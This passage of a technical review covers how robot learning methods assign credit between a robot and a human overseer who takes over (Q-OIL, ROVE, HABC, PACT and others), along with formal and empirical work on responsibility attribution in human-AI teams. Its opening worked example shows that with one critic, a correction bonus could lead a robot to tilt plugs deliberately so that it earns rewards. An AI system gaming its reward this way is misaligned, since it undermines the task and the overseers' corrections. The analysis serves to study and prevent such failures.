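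Suppose the bonus is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the robot has learned to repeat the overseer's actions at steps 7 and 8. The extra value that each step gets from the bonus is:

| Step | What happens | One critic | Two critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tilt | 1.39 | 0 |
| 5 | Futile push | 1.54 | 0 |
| 6 | Futile push | 1.71 | 0 |
| 7 | Correction | 1.90 | 1 |
| 8 | Correction | 1 | 1 |
| 9–10 | Insertion | 0 | 0 |

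For the push at step 6, the single critic adds 0.9 for the correction at step 7 and 0.81 for the one at step 8. For the tilt, it adds 0.9³ + 0.9⁴, or about 1.39, for the same two corrections.

The discounted task reward at step 4 is 0.53 if the robot tilts the plug and 0.9 if it inserts the plug without tilting it. With one critic, the leak raises the value of tilting to 0.53 + 1.39 = 1.92, so the robot would learn to tilt plugs on purpose. With two critics, tilting is still worth 0.53, so the robot would learn to insert the plug without tilting it.

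Teegavarapu and colleagues used much smaller bonuses, 0.025 in most experiments and 0.1 for the vision-language-action models. In the plug episode, one critic would make tilting attractive only if the bonus were above about 0.27. But real corrections can last much longer than two steps, so a small bonus can add up. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.025 over a 20-step correction is worth about 0.45 when the correction starts.

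Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the design in simulation with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. Success was stable across this range with two critics but fell as the bonus increased with only one. In a simple navigation task on a 20-by-20 grid, the single critic came to overestimate the value of every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching its goal.

They also argue that the bonus fades by itself, because the robot needs fewer corrections as it improves, so corrections make up a shrinking share of the data. This seems to depend on the robot repeating the corrections itself. If the robot performed 90% of the recorded straightenings and received no bonus for them, the average bonus for straightening would be 0.1. If only the overseer ever straightened a plug, the average would stay at 1.

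The clearest test of the bonus used two-armed robots controlled by a pretrained vision-language-action model. The model stayed fixed, and a smaller policy learned to adjust its actions. The comparison method, BC+RL, also combines reinforcement learning with some copying of the corrections. It is identical to Q-OIL with a bonus of 0.

| | BC+RL | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% |
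| Pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 30% | 70% |
| Training steps under human control, bottle task | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Training steps under human control, coffee task | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bottle task had 30 test attempts and the coffee task only 10, so the coffee result was seven successes against three. On three tasks with a single robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than the other methods', and it needed almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training on that arm.

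Q-OIL's lead depended on how good the corrections were. Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated correctors of four skill levels. When the corrector always succeeded at the task, most methods learned quickly, and simple copying with HG-DAgger did about as well as the rest. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest correctors, who succeeded 42–58% of the time. Poor corrections slowed Q-OIL too, but less than they slowed the other methods.

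Even with two critics, some of the bonus spreads to situations that resemble the correction, because neural networks give similar values to similar inputs. Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge this and see it as partly useful, since it encourages the robot to explore beyond the exact states in which someone helped it.

### When the corrections are poor

The problem with labeling every correction positive is most obvious in humanoid robots. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the humanoid with their whole body and tries to match its pose before taking over. The match is never perfect, and the operator can't feel what the robot's hands are touching. Even skilled operators often hesitate or pull their hands back before they start to help.

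*ROVE* therefore divides an episode with a takeover into three stages: the robot's own attempt, an adaptation stage in which the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage in which the operator makes real progress. Like RECAP, it subtracts 1 from the reward at each step and trains the policy with positive and negative labels, but it doesn't automatically label corrections as positive. An action gets a positive label only if its advantage is in the top 30%, whoever performed it.

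*ROVE*'s value function is deliberately optimistic. It gives the error a weight of 0.7 when the target is higher than the current estimate and 0.3 when it is lower. If half the attempts from some position take another 10 steps and the other half take 50, an ordinary average gives −30, while *ROVE*'s estimate is −22. The estimate therefore reflects the better recoveries more than the clumsy ones. For each task, the value function also learns from 180 videos of people doing the task with their own hands, half of which show failures.

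*ROVE* also applies a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation stage, the same as for a failed attempt. This largely fixes RECAP's problem with rescued episodes, because the robot's actions before the takeover no longer benefit from the rescue. In the example of the hasty approach, the one-in-four chance of a jam would add an average penalty of 125, far more than the robot gains by saving a few steps. But like RLIF's penalty, *ROVE*'s makes good actions look bad if the operator is overcautious.

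The humanoid learned to wipe marks off a whiteboard and to put bread in a toaster. Over three rounds of training, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task (20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task (30 trials). A robot trained with HG-DAgger, which copied all of the corrections, did worse on both tasks than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated as the operators had. Copying poor corrections can therefore be worse than not using them.

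*ROVE* also had a higher average success rate than a version of RECAP on the same robot. That version already left the adaptation stage out of its automatic positive labels, so it avoided labeling the worst of the operators' hesitation as positive. But the two methods trained their value functions differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the labels.

In a further test on the whiteboard task, moving the penalty from the end of the adaptation stage to the moment of takeover reduced success from 65% to 50%, though this is a difference of only three attempts in 20 trials. Both versions looked 50 steps ahead; the standard version, which looks 16 steps ahead, reached 80%. Success probably fell because the operator's fumbling then counts as part of the recovery, and the optimistic value function gives it the high value of the eventual success. *ROVE* concludes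 that it is safer to mark the end of adaptation too late than too early, since a late boundary only loses a few good actions.

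## The case for crediting only the agent's last segment

Hierarchical Advantage-Weighted Behavior Cloning (HABC) comes from the June 2026 paper by Fang and colleagues on vision-language-action models. It divides an episode by who was in control, which the robot's log already records, rather than by how well the operator is doing, as *ROVE* does.

They argue that the outcome of an episode with a takeover could be due to the agent, the person or both, and that a single label of success or failure can't show which. Once the person hands back control for the last time, however, the agent finishes alone, so Fang and colleagues attribute the outcome to the agent from that point on. (The legal principle that responsibility follows control is similar.) Their rule is:

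- If nobody takes over, every step gets the episode's outcome as its label.
- If somebody does, only the agent's segment after the last takeover gets the label.
- The policy copies the corrections, which get no outcome label.
- The agent's earlier segments stay in the stored data without a label.

| Steps | What happens | Outcome label | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Good approach | None | None |
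| 4–6 | Tilt and futile pushing | None | None |
| 7–8 | Correction | None | The robot copies it |
| 9–10 | Insertion | Success | The robot copies it, with a variable weight |

The tilt and the pushing therefore get no credit for the insertion. If the robot dropped the plug at step 10, the overseer's corrections would get no blame either.

### Two critics and one weight

HABC trains two critics. The first estimates *p*, the chance that the robot will succeed from its current state, and learns from every labeled step. The second estimates how many steps remain, written as a negative number, and learns only from successes because a failed attempt never reaches the goal. Fang and colleagues separate the two because the first is most useful when the robot often fails, since it shows which actions keep success possible, while the second is most useful when the robot nearly always succeeds and only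 speed distinguishes a good action from a mediocre one.

Each critic gives an advantage, where a prime marks the next state:

A<sub>success</sub> = ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) − ln(p / (1 − p))

A<sub>speed</sub> = −1 + V<sub>speed</sub>(s′) − V<sub>speed</sub>(s)

The logarithms keep small differences visible when success is almost certain, so a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 counts about as much as one from 0.50 to 0.67. A<sub>speed</sub> is 0 if the action brings the goal one step nearer and −1 if it makes no progress. HABC blends the two advantages into a weight:

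weight = 1 + tanh((1 − p) × A<sub>success</sub> + p × A<sub>speed</sub>)

The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so the weight lies between 0 and 2. An action that raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5 at normal speed gets a weight of 1.80. An idle step while the chance stays at 0.9 gets a weight of 0.28.

The policy learns by copying recorded actions, and the weight sets how much each action counts in the training loss. Only the agent's labeled steps from successful episodes get this calculated weight. Demonstrations and corrections get a weight of 1, and the agent's labeled steps from failed episodes get 0. HABC then rescales the weights to average 1. In a later phase, which Fang and colleagues call intervention reweighting, corrections get the calculated weight too.

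The boundary between controllers applies fully only to the success critic. The speed critic also learns from successful corrections, so its estimates reflect the person's skill. In the plug episode, its targets for steps 7 to 10 are −3, −2, −1 and 0, so it would learn that a stuck plug is three steps from the end, even if the robot alone would need twenty. Since the blended weight depends mostly on speed when *p* is high, this could make getting stuck seem less of a setback than it is for a robot working alone.

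### Results with bags and pouches

Fang and colleagues tested HABC on a two-armed robot handling soft objects. Training on each task began with 200 demonstrations, and each later round added 100 episodes. They ran 50 trials for every version of the policy:

| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC, equal budget | HABC, best later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a pouch and zip it | 36% | 60% | 92% |
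| Open a paper bag, stand it up and insert a bottle | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Put three items in a bag and pull the drawstring | 12% | 22% | 38% |

In the equal-budget comparison, HABC had the highest success rate on all three tasks. On the drawstring bag, though, it had 11 successes, compared with 6 for demonstrations. The last column comes from further rounds of training with intervention reweighting. It shows the result for the best version found, and picking the best result tends to overstate how good that version is.

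The evidence for the speed critic is fairly direct. Successful attempts were shorter on all three tasks, by 55, 162 and 32 frames, when HABC used both the speed critic and the success critic than when it used the success critic alone.

Fang and colleagues did not report a test of the boundary rule alone. The closest comparison is between the version of HABC with only the success critic and a simplified form of RECAP. The simplified RECAP did worse on every task, but it lacked the boundary rule and also used a different critic and a hard cutoff. The cutoff kept only 19–27% of the robot's own steps, whereas HABC adjusts their weights gradually. Any of these differences could explain the result. A clean test would train HABC twice, once with its own rule and once with the outcome label on all the agent's steps. As of early December 2026, no later publication appears to have run this test or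 adopted the rule.

The data collection raises a further doubt. When an attempt was failing, the operator took over about half the time and, according to the paper's appendix, completed the task. An episode that ends under human control has no last agent segment to credit. In these experiments the rule may therefore have worked mostly by leaving out the agent's actions before the takeover.

Leaving those episodes out also inflates the success critic's estimates. Suppose the pouch robot succeeds in 36 of 100 attempts, and the operator finishes 32 of the 64 that would have failed. The labeled data then contains 36 successes and 32 failures, so the critic's average estimate is 53% instead of 36%. Dropping the takeovers from the log of 100 attempts causes the same bias.

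HABC's formula removes much of the harm. If the operator rescues a random half of the failing attempts, the odds of success double in every state. This adds ln 2 to both logarithms in A<sub>success</sub>, and the subtraction cancels it. The inflated *p* still makes the weight depend more on speed than it should. If the operator rescues only certain kinds of failure, the amounts added to the logarithms differ between states and no longer cancel.

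### Good actions left out

The rule discards the good approach at steps 1 to 3 along with the errors that follow. This matters little if the robot has plenty of other examples of a good approach. It had them in Fang and colleagues' experiments, which kept the demonstrations and the robot's unassisted successes.

Performance can fall sharply when such examples are missing. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot only on a person's recoveries from its failures. On the main set of new failures, it recovered 51.9% of the time, 29.4 percentage points more than a robot given the same amount of training on demonstrations. From ordinary starting positions, however, its success rate fell from 43.9% before this training to 14.0%. Forgetting the task explained only part of the drop, as the robot had also picked up the operator's slower movements and often ran out of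 time. Mixing in demonstrations reduced the drop from 30.0 to 16.5 points, but hardly helped under a stricter time limit. The experiment had one operator and one training run per method.

A similar filter had already appeared in imitation learning. In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm with a many-jointed hand. From each assisted attempt, they kept only the part from the last takeover to the end, including the correction. They argue that attempts with several takeovers are incoherent and that the robot's actions before a takeover are poor or wrong. The second reason fits steps 4 to 6 of the plug episode but not steps 1 to 3. After three rounds, the robot pulled a tissue from a pack in 19 of 20 trials and picked up a soft toy in 13 of 20. Without the extra weight that *DexHiL* gives to corrections, it succeeded in 16 and 4 trials, respectively. Han and colleagues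 did not test the filter separately.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, object to discarding a whole attempt when only part of it went wrong. They trained a model to divide video of the robot's own attempts into four kinds of segment: progress, idling, actions that cause a failure, and recovery. Their system trains on the progress and recovery segments and drops the others. In the plug episode, a system like this should keep steps 1 to 3 and drop steps 4 to 6.

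Zhai and colleagues compared training with and without the sorted segments on four laboratory tasks, such as moving test tubes between racks, using the same number of human recoveries. Success rates improved 1.5 to 3 times as much with the sorted segments. This is good evidence that a robot's own imperfect attempts are worth keeping, but it doesn't show how much the segments before a takeover contribute, because the comparison method used none of the robot's own steps.

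### A mistake that gets no blame

HABC never labels the tilt in the plug episode as a mistake. It can learn that tilting is bad only from other episodes, mainly failures in which nobody intervened. Fang and colleagues' operators did not intervene in about half of the failing attempts, so their success critic had such examples. If an overseer rescued every tilted plug, the critic would have no examples of a tilt leading to failure without intervention.

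Even a critic that detects the mistake has limited influence, because the weights can't be negative. Suppose the robot tilts a plug but then succeeds without help. If tilting lowered the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.1 without slowing the robot down, the tilt would get a weight of 0.39, so the robot would still copy it, though less than other actions.

Two other methods treat the steps before a takeover as evidence of what went wrong. *OopsieRecover* (2026) sets aside a fixed number of steps just before the takeover as examples of the failing behavior. *FlowPRO* (2026) has the operator rewind the robot to a point just before its error, restore the scene and demonstrate the right action from there. The robot's original attempt becomes a negative example and the demonstration a positive one, both from the same starting point. The plug robot's operator would rewind to the start of step 4,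 so the negative example would include the tilt but not the approach. Restoring the scene each time adds work for the operator.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, look for the bad stretch automatically. Their method, PACT, builds on HIL-SERL and first trains a small network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how far along a task is. If the estimate drops noticeably before a takeover, PACT marks a bad stretch from that point until progress resumes or the person steps in. It then lowers the value targets in that stretch by

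e<sup>−3d</sup> × max(Q(robot's action) − Q(person's action), 0)

where *d* runs from 1 at the start of the stretch to 0 at its end. The two values in the second factor are the critic's estimates at the moment of takeover. The penalty therefore applies only while the critic wrongly prefers the robot's action to the person's.

Suppose PACT marks steps 4 to 6, and at step 7 the critic values pushing at 0.6 and straightening at 0.4. The penalties are 0.01 for the tilt, 0.045 for the first push and 0.2 for the second. Steps 1 to 3 keep their credit, which is better than leaving them out. But the tilt gets only a twentieth of the second push's penalty, because Liu and colleagues assume that later actions are more clearly connected to the takeover. When the overseer reacts late, that assumption assigns most of the penalty to the wrong steps.

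On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT nevertheless raised average success from HIL-SERL's 58.0% to 82.5% and cut the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%. On an insertion task, success after 30 minutes of training was 90% for the full method and 60% without the penalty and the search for bad stretches. This comparison tests how to treat the steps before a takeover much more directly than anything in Fang and colleagues' paper. The result supports penalizing bad steps over crediting them, but Liu and colleagues did not try simply leaving them out. They also warn that their progress estimate can go wrong when tasks are repetitive or progress is unsteady.

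In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) compared three ways of weighting a two-armed sandwich-making robot's own steps in episodes with a takeover, and changed nothing else. The first gave all these steps the same weight, the second dropped those that a critic judged to be failing, and the third scaled each step by its advantage. The robot completed 14 of 20 sandwiches with equal weights and 17 of 20 with each of the other two, a difference that could easily be chance. With equal weights it also went back four times for an ingredient it had already placed, which it never did with the others.

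HABC's own critic might be able to find mistakes in the same way. In one attempt that Fang and colleagues show, the critic's estimate of the chance of success dropped sharply when the robot missed a grasp, then recovered while a person corrected the robot. Such a drop could identify the tilt at step 4, but HABC doesn't use these drops to weight the steps before a takeover.

### Judging the agent after a repair

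When the agent finishes the task, the rule credits it for succeeding from a situation that a person has just corrected. At step 9 the plug is straight and in front of the socket, so success from there is little evidence of whether the robot could have reached that position. The label is still correct, because the critic estimates the chance of success from a particular state. But if the overseer rescues every tilted plug, the critic gets labels only for straight plugs and has to extrapolate to tilted ones.

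The overseer can also make a bad repair. Suppose the overseer bends a pin at step 8, the robot's cameras don't show the bend, and the plug then jams. Steps 9 and 10 get a failure label for something the overseer did. This does little harm to the policy, because HABC just doesn't train it to copy those two steps, but the critic learns to underestimate the chance of success when a plug looks straight.

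### Reliance on the log

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule needs reliable records of when control changed hands, and that errors in those records would corrupt the success critic. If the log missed the takeover in the plug episode, HABC would treat all ten steps as the robot's own and credit the tilt with the success.

Even in an accurate log, the boundary can be in an unhelpful place. *AutoIntervene* (2026) points out that when a person returns control depends on their judgment and on when they press the button, so a correction can continue into situations the robot already handles well. If the overseer in the plug episode kept control through step 9, only step 10 would get the outcome label. *AutoIntervene* returns control automatically once the situation and the robot's proposed action again resemble the demonstrations. This led to a higher average success rate over seven tasks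 than letting the operator decide.

The start of a takeover is no more precise. Sa and colleagues say the record of human control can't serve directly as a label for mistakes, because people react after the error. They move the start of the mistake back by 1.5 seconds and exclude the 3.5 seconds before that as ambiguous. HABC doesn't need this adjustment because it leaves out everything before the takeover. That is an advantage of the rule, but it is also why the good approach gets no credit.

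The log also doesn't record whether a correction was any good, yet HABC initially copies every correction at full weight. When Teegavarapu and colleagues studied eight people supervising simulated robots, the person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. Intervention reweighting could reduce the influence of worse corrections. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the average weight on corrections stayed between 0.95 and 1.1, so by their critic's estimates, the corrections were on the whole about useful enough to justify the fixed weight of 1.

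## The case for asking what would have happened otherwise

HABC credits the agent with the outcome because the agent was in control at the end, even if a person had already done the hard part. On a rival view, a controller deserves credit for the difference its choices made, which is judged by asking what would have happened if it had acted otherwise.

### The difference an action makes

The counterfactual contribution of an action is the chance of success after that action minus the chance of success after an alternative. The table applies this definition to the plug episode, using the earlier figures. When the robot works alone, its chance of success is 0.8 after a good approach and 0.1 after any mistake. When the overseer is standing by, the chance is 0.9 in either case. If the robot tilts one plug in five, its solo chance is 0.975 when it keeps the plug straight.

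| Steps | What happened | Alternative | Contribution, overseer present | Contribution, robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Good approach | Missing the socket | 0 | +0.7 |
| 4 | Tilt | Keeping the plug straight | 0 | −0.875 |
| 5–6 | Futile pushing | Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| 7–8 | Correction | Leaving the robot to it | +0.8 | – |
| 9–10 | Insertion | Dropping the plug | +0.1 | +0.9 |

When the overseer is reliable, the correction gets nearly all the credit. The robot gets no blame for the tilt. It also gets no credit for the good approach, because the overseer would have made up for a bad one.

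An action's score also depends on the alternative it is compared with. For the robot working alone, tilting scores −0.875 compared with keeping the plug straight, −0.7 compared with what the robot usually does at step 4, and 0 compared with dropping the plug. The −0.7 is the advantage from reinforcement learning, which always uses the policy's average behavior as the alternative. Someone judging responsibility has no such default and must choose an alternative, such as what a careful controller would have done.

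### Causes that are each sufficient

Lawyers often use a simpler, yes-or-no version of the question. Under the "but-for" test, an action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test gives the wrong answer when there is a backup cause. Suppose the robot's push bends the socket's pins, and the overseer then makes a clumsy correction that would have bent them anyway. The pins would have ended up bent without the push, so the push fails the test even though it did the damage.

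Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility:

1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. Chockler and Halpern also discuss two children who throw rocks at a bottle. The first child's rock breaks it, and the second child's would have done so a moment later. The first child's degree is 1/2 and the second child's is 0. By the same reasoning, the robot's degree of responsibility for the bent pins is 1/2 and the overseer's is 0.

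This gets the order of events right, but it halves the robot's responsibility because the overseer happened to be clumsy. With a skilled overseer, the same push would have a degree of 1.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what a person knew. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, the responsibility each could expect to have when firing. Suppose one robot gripper in ten is loose and will drop the plug, and an overseer hands back control without being able to tell whether this one is loose. The overseer's degree of blame is 1/10 either way. Chockler and Halpern add that in a legal argument, what someone should have known may matter more than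 what they did know.

### Dividing a joint result

Counterfactual contributions often don't add up to the result. Suppose a task succeeds 20% of the time with the agent alone, 70% with the overseer alone, 96% with both, and 0% with neither. Removing the agent from the pair lowers the success rate by 26 percentage points, and removing the overseer lowers it by 76. These contributions add up to 102 points, which is more than the 96 points the pair achieves together.

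The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, fixes this by imagining that the parties join one at a time. Each party gets the average of what it adds over every possible order of joining:

| | Joins first | Joins second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 0.96 − 0.7 = 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Overseer | 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 | 0.96 − 0.2 = 0.76 | 0.73 |

The shares now add up to 0.96. With two parties, each gets its solo success rate plus half of whatever the pair achieves beyond the sum of the two solo rates, here half of 0.06.

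That surplus can be large. In Zhou and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, the joint success rate was 77.4%, which is 34.6 points above the sum of the solo rates (8.3% for the robot and 34.5% for people). The Shapley value splits this surplus equally, so it credits the robot with 25.6 points and the people with 51.8. Most of the robot's credit therefore comes from the equal split, which is a convention. The experiment doesn't show that each side produced half of the surplus.

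These shares also describe a partnership over many attempts. They don't show that the mistake in the plug episode was at step 4.

The Shapley value can also be used to assign blame. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) start from the gap between a team's actual performance and the best it could achieve, then ask how much of that gap would close if one or more parties switched to the best available policy. The Shapley value is attractive here because, by a standard theorem, it is the only method that divides up the whole gap, treats equal contributors equally, and bases a party's blame only on what that party adds, with more blame for adding more.

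Triantafyllou and colleagues found a serious drawback to assigning blame by the Shapley value when one party can override another. In their simulation, two programs steered the same piece across a grid. The second could override the first, at a penalty, and it planned its overrides using a model of how the first behaved. It helped the team most when this model was accurate, but its blame under the Shapley value was not lowest then.

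An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Taking over often helps a flawed robot but interrupts a perfect one:

| | Flawed robot | Perfect robot |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer takes over rarely | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Overseer takes over often | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The actual robot is flawed, so the overseer should take over often. The overseer's Shapley blame is the average of what a better overseer would gain with the actual robot and what a better overseer would gain if the robot also did its best. An overseer who takes over often gets (0 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.10, while one who takes over rarely gets (0.05 + 0) / 2 = 0.025. The overseer who made the better choice gets four times the blame because half of the calculation assumes that the robot does its best.

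Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Any method that distributes the whole gap, treats equal contributors equally and gives no blame to a party that makes no difference must sometimes give a party more blame for improving the team's performance. Their own alternative, average participation, largely avoids this but leaves part of the gap unassigned. Blaming each party only for what it could have fixed by itself avoids the problem completely but can leave everyone blameless. In another of their simulations, four programs failed because none made a certain move. When success required at least two programs to make it, no program could have improved the result alone, so each got zero blame.

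### Decisions that affect later decisions

In an episode with a takeover, changing one action changes what the other party does next. If the robot had not tilted the plug, the overseer would not have reached for the controls. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that definitions of cause designed for single events can fail in such cases.

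In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If the bodyguard had protected the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard's choice made no difference. But Halpern and Pearl's influential definition of causation allows us to hold the assassin's action fixed while changing the bodyguard's. The antidote and poison are then in the same glass and the victim lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death.

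The same reasoning would credit a robot for its own mistake. Suppose the robot tilts the plug left and the overseer twists it back to the right. Removing the tilt but keeping the twist would leave the plug crooked and unable to go in, so the tilt counts as a cause of success. This is absurd, since the overseer twisted the plug only because of the tilt.

Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition avoids both errors with two conditions. First, an action can be part of a cause only if the party choosing it would have had the same information in the imagined version of events. Second, the set of changes must be as small as possible. Removing the overseer's twist is enough to make the attempt fail, so the tilt does not need to change and is not a cause of success.

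The degree of responsibility also has a loophole. An assassin poisons a glass, and would have poisoned it a minute later if it had still been clean. Saving the victim would take two changes, so the assassin's degree is 1/2. An assassin with no backup plan has a degree of 1. A robot could reduce its responsibility in the same way, by being so prone to tilting the plug that it would have tilted it at step 5 if it hadn't at step 4. The 2022 paper closes the loophole by not counting changes to a party's own later actions, which gives both assassins a degree of 1.

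To see how much the definitions matter, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated 250 rounds of a card game between two teams of two. In games where the two players under study took 12 actions in total, the Halpern–Pearl definition usually misclassified at least two of them, judged by the new conditions. The largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility from correcting such errors was 50–112%, depending on the formula, and typical changes were smaller. Even a simple game could have many explanations. One that ended in a 0–0 draw after five turns had 19 different minimal sets of changes that would have won it.

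### A clinician who can override the AI

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) applied these ideas to a simulated hospital. In each of up to 20 rounds, an AI recommends a treatment for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a simulated clinician accepts it or substitutes another. The AI learned from slightly wrong figures for how well two of the treatments work, so the clinician has reason to override it. A trust setting determines how often the clinician accepts the AI's recommendation.

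Suppose the patient dies, and a different recommendation from the AI would probably have saved them. That other recommendation may have been no better for the patient, and may have helped only by prompting the clinician to step in, so the AI's error may look worse than it was. To measure this, Triantafyllou and colleagues replay the case with the AI's actual recommendations, but with the clinician acting as they would have if the AI had made the other one. Any improvement in the patient's chances must then have come through the clinician, and they call this the clinician-specific effect.

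The analysis covered failed cases in which changing one action would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even with trust at 0.6, the clinician-specific effect was above 0.75 for close to 40% of these actions by the AI. Much of the AI's apparent influence on the patient therefore came through its influence on the clinician. The average effect fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything.

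Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, went on to divide up the full effect of an action. In one failed case, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden it and given drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. The decomposition has two parts:

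- 0.374, or 45.6%, comes from what the clinician and the AI would have done differently in later steps.
- 0.446, or 54.4%, comes from the change in the patient's condition.

The clinician's and the AI's separate effects don't add up to the first part. The mismatch was as large as 95% across 8,728 alternative actions, so the 2024 paper uses the Shapley value to divide this part between them. In the example, the AI gets the larger share. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician could be expected to foresee how a drug affects a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond. The clinician would then get 73.5% of the blame for the decision, and the AI's responses would account for the other 26.5%.

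This kind of decomposition could reveal the harm done by the tilt in the plug episode. Suppose that a straight plug always goes in, a tilted one never does without help, and the overseer's rescue always works. Keeping the plug straight would then have made no difference to the outcome, but this zero is the sum of two effects. The effect through later actions is −1, because if the plug were tilted and everyone acted as though it were straight, nobody would correct it and the attempt would fail. The effect of the straight plug itself is +1. The rescue exactly cancelled the harm from the tilt, so both effects are hidden if we credit every step with the outcome or take the simple counterfactual contribution with the overseer present. Triantafyllou and colleagues developed the method for reviewing decisions after the fact, but haven't used it to train an agent.

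### What each party should have known

All of these methods assign no responsibility to a party that made no difference. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, reject this rule for systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They also object that the Shapley value can give a party more blame just for doing more of the work.

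Their rule asks whether the error would have happened if a person had made the decision alone, and whether the AI asked for help:

| | AI asked for help | AI did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone would have been right | – | AI and the designer of its flagging system |
| A person alone would also have been wrong | The person | AI and the designer of its flagging system |

The bottom-right case is the unusual one. Asking for help would have changed nothing, but Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designer responsible, because a responsible system should always consider whether a person could help. They are judging conduct against a standard rather than measuring its effect.

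One test of the rule used chest X-rays, with a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one in place of a doctor. The combined system made 158 errors, 73 of which the stronger network would have avoided. Of the other 85, the AI had flagged only 2. The rule therefore assigns 156 errors to the AI and its designer and 2 to the stronger network, whereas a purely counterfactual rule would assign 73 to the AI.

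With so few flags, the rule mostly shows that the AI was overconfident. That is useful to know, but the rule fits a takeover less well, because Qi and colleagues don't cover sequences of decisions and the person in their setup acts only when asked. The plug robot's overseer has to notice the problem unprompted. If the robot never asks for help, the rule would assign blame for every failure to the robot and its designer, even if the overseer was looking at a phone.

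### How people judge a shared drive

Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, tested whether people reason counterfactually when control passes between a human and an AI. They showed 50 participants animated car trips across a small grid of streets, with a human and an AI sharing the driving. Only the human knew which roads were closed, and only the AI knew where traffic was heavy. At some point, the AI asked the human who should drive the rest of the way. The car failed to arrive on time in all 16 trips, and participants rated each driver's responsibility from 0 to 100.

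The trips formed eight matched pairs. Each of the two drivers did the same things in both trips of a pair. The only difference was a traffic spot on the road not taken, so the opposite decision about who should drive would have got the car there on time in one trip but not in the other. If people care about what would have happened otherwise, they should blame the human more in the trip where the opposite decision would have got the car there on time.

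Responsibility was only slightly higher, by 6.48 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.75 to 13.78, so the true effect could be zero. The effect seemed larger when the human's decision was unwise given what they knew, but that difference was even less certain (7.27 points, with an interval from −5.67 to 22.94).

Tsirtsis and colleagues then compared ways of predicting the average rating for each trip. Their model of the human's responsibility combines the chance that the opposite decision would have led to success with how much that decision was to be expected, given what the human believed at the time. For the AI, it uses the chance of success without any help from the AI, plus whatever responsibility the human doesn't get. The table gives the correlation of each prediction with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match:

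| | Counterfactual model | Time in control |
|---|---|---|
| Human's responsibility | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| AI's responsibility | 0.64 | 0.96 |

People therefore seem to have judged the human by the quality of a choice and the AI by how long it drove. But the AI's ratings hardly varied from trip to trip, so its 0.96 is based on small differences.

The human's 0.83 is also weaker support for counterfactual reasoning than it appears. When Tsirtsis and colleagues tested parts of the model separately, the chance that the opposite decision would have succeeded was the worst predictor. A measure of how much the opposite decision was to be expected did nearly as well alone as the full model. Participants apparently cared more about whether the human should have known better than about whether the opposite decision would have helped, which is closer to Chockler and Halpern's idea of blame than to their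 degree of responsibility.

Participants also differed a great deal. For 21 of the 50, time in control was the best predictor of how responsible they judged the human to be, and the full counterfactual model was best for only 3. The model therefore fits the average judgment better than it fits most individuals' judgments. Control changed hands at most once per trip, so the study can't show how people judge repeated handovers.

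Participants held the human more responsible than the AI overall. In separate experiments with harmful outcomes, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) likewise found that when a human and an AI both intended the harm, people saw the human as more of a cause than the AI.

### What the method has to know

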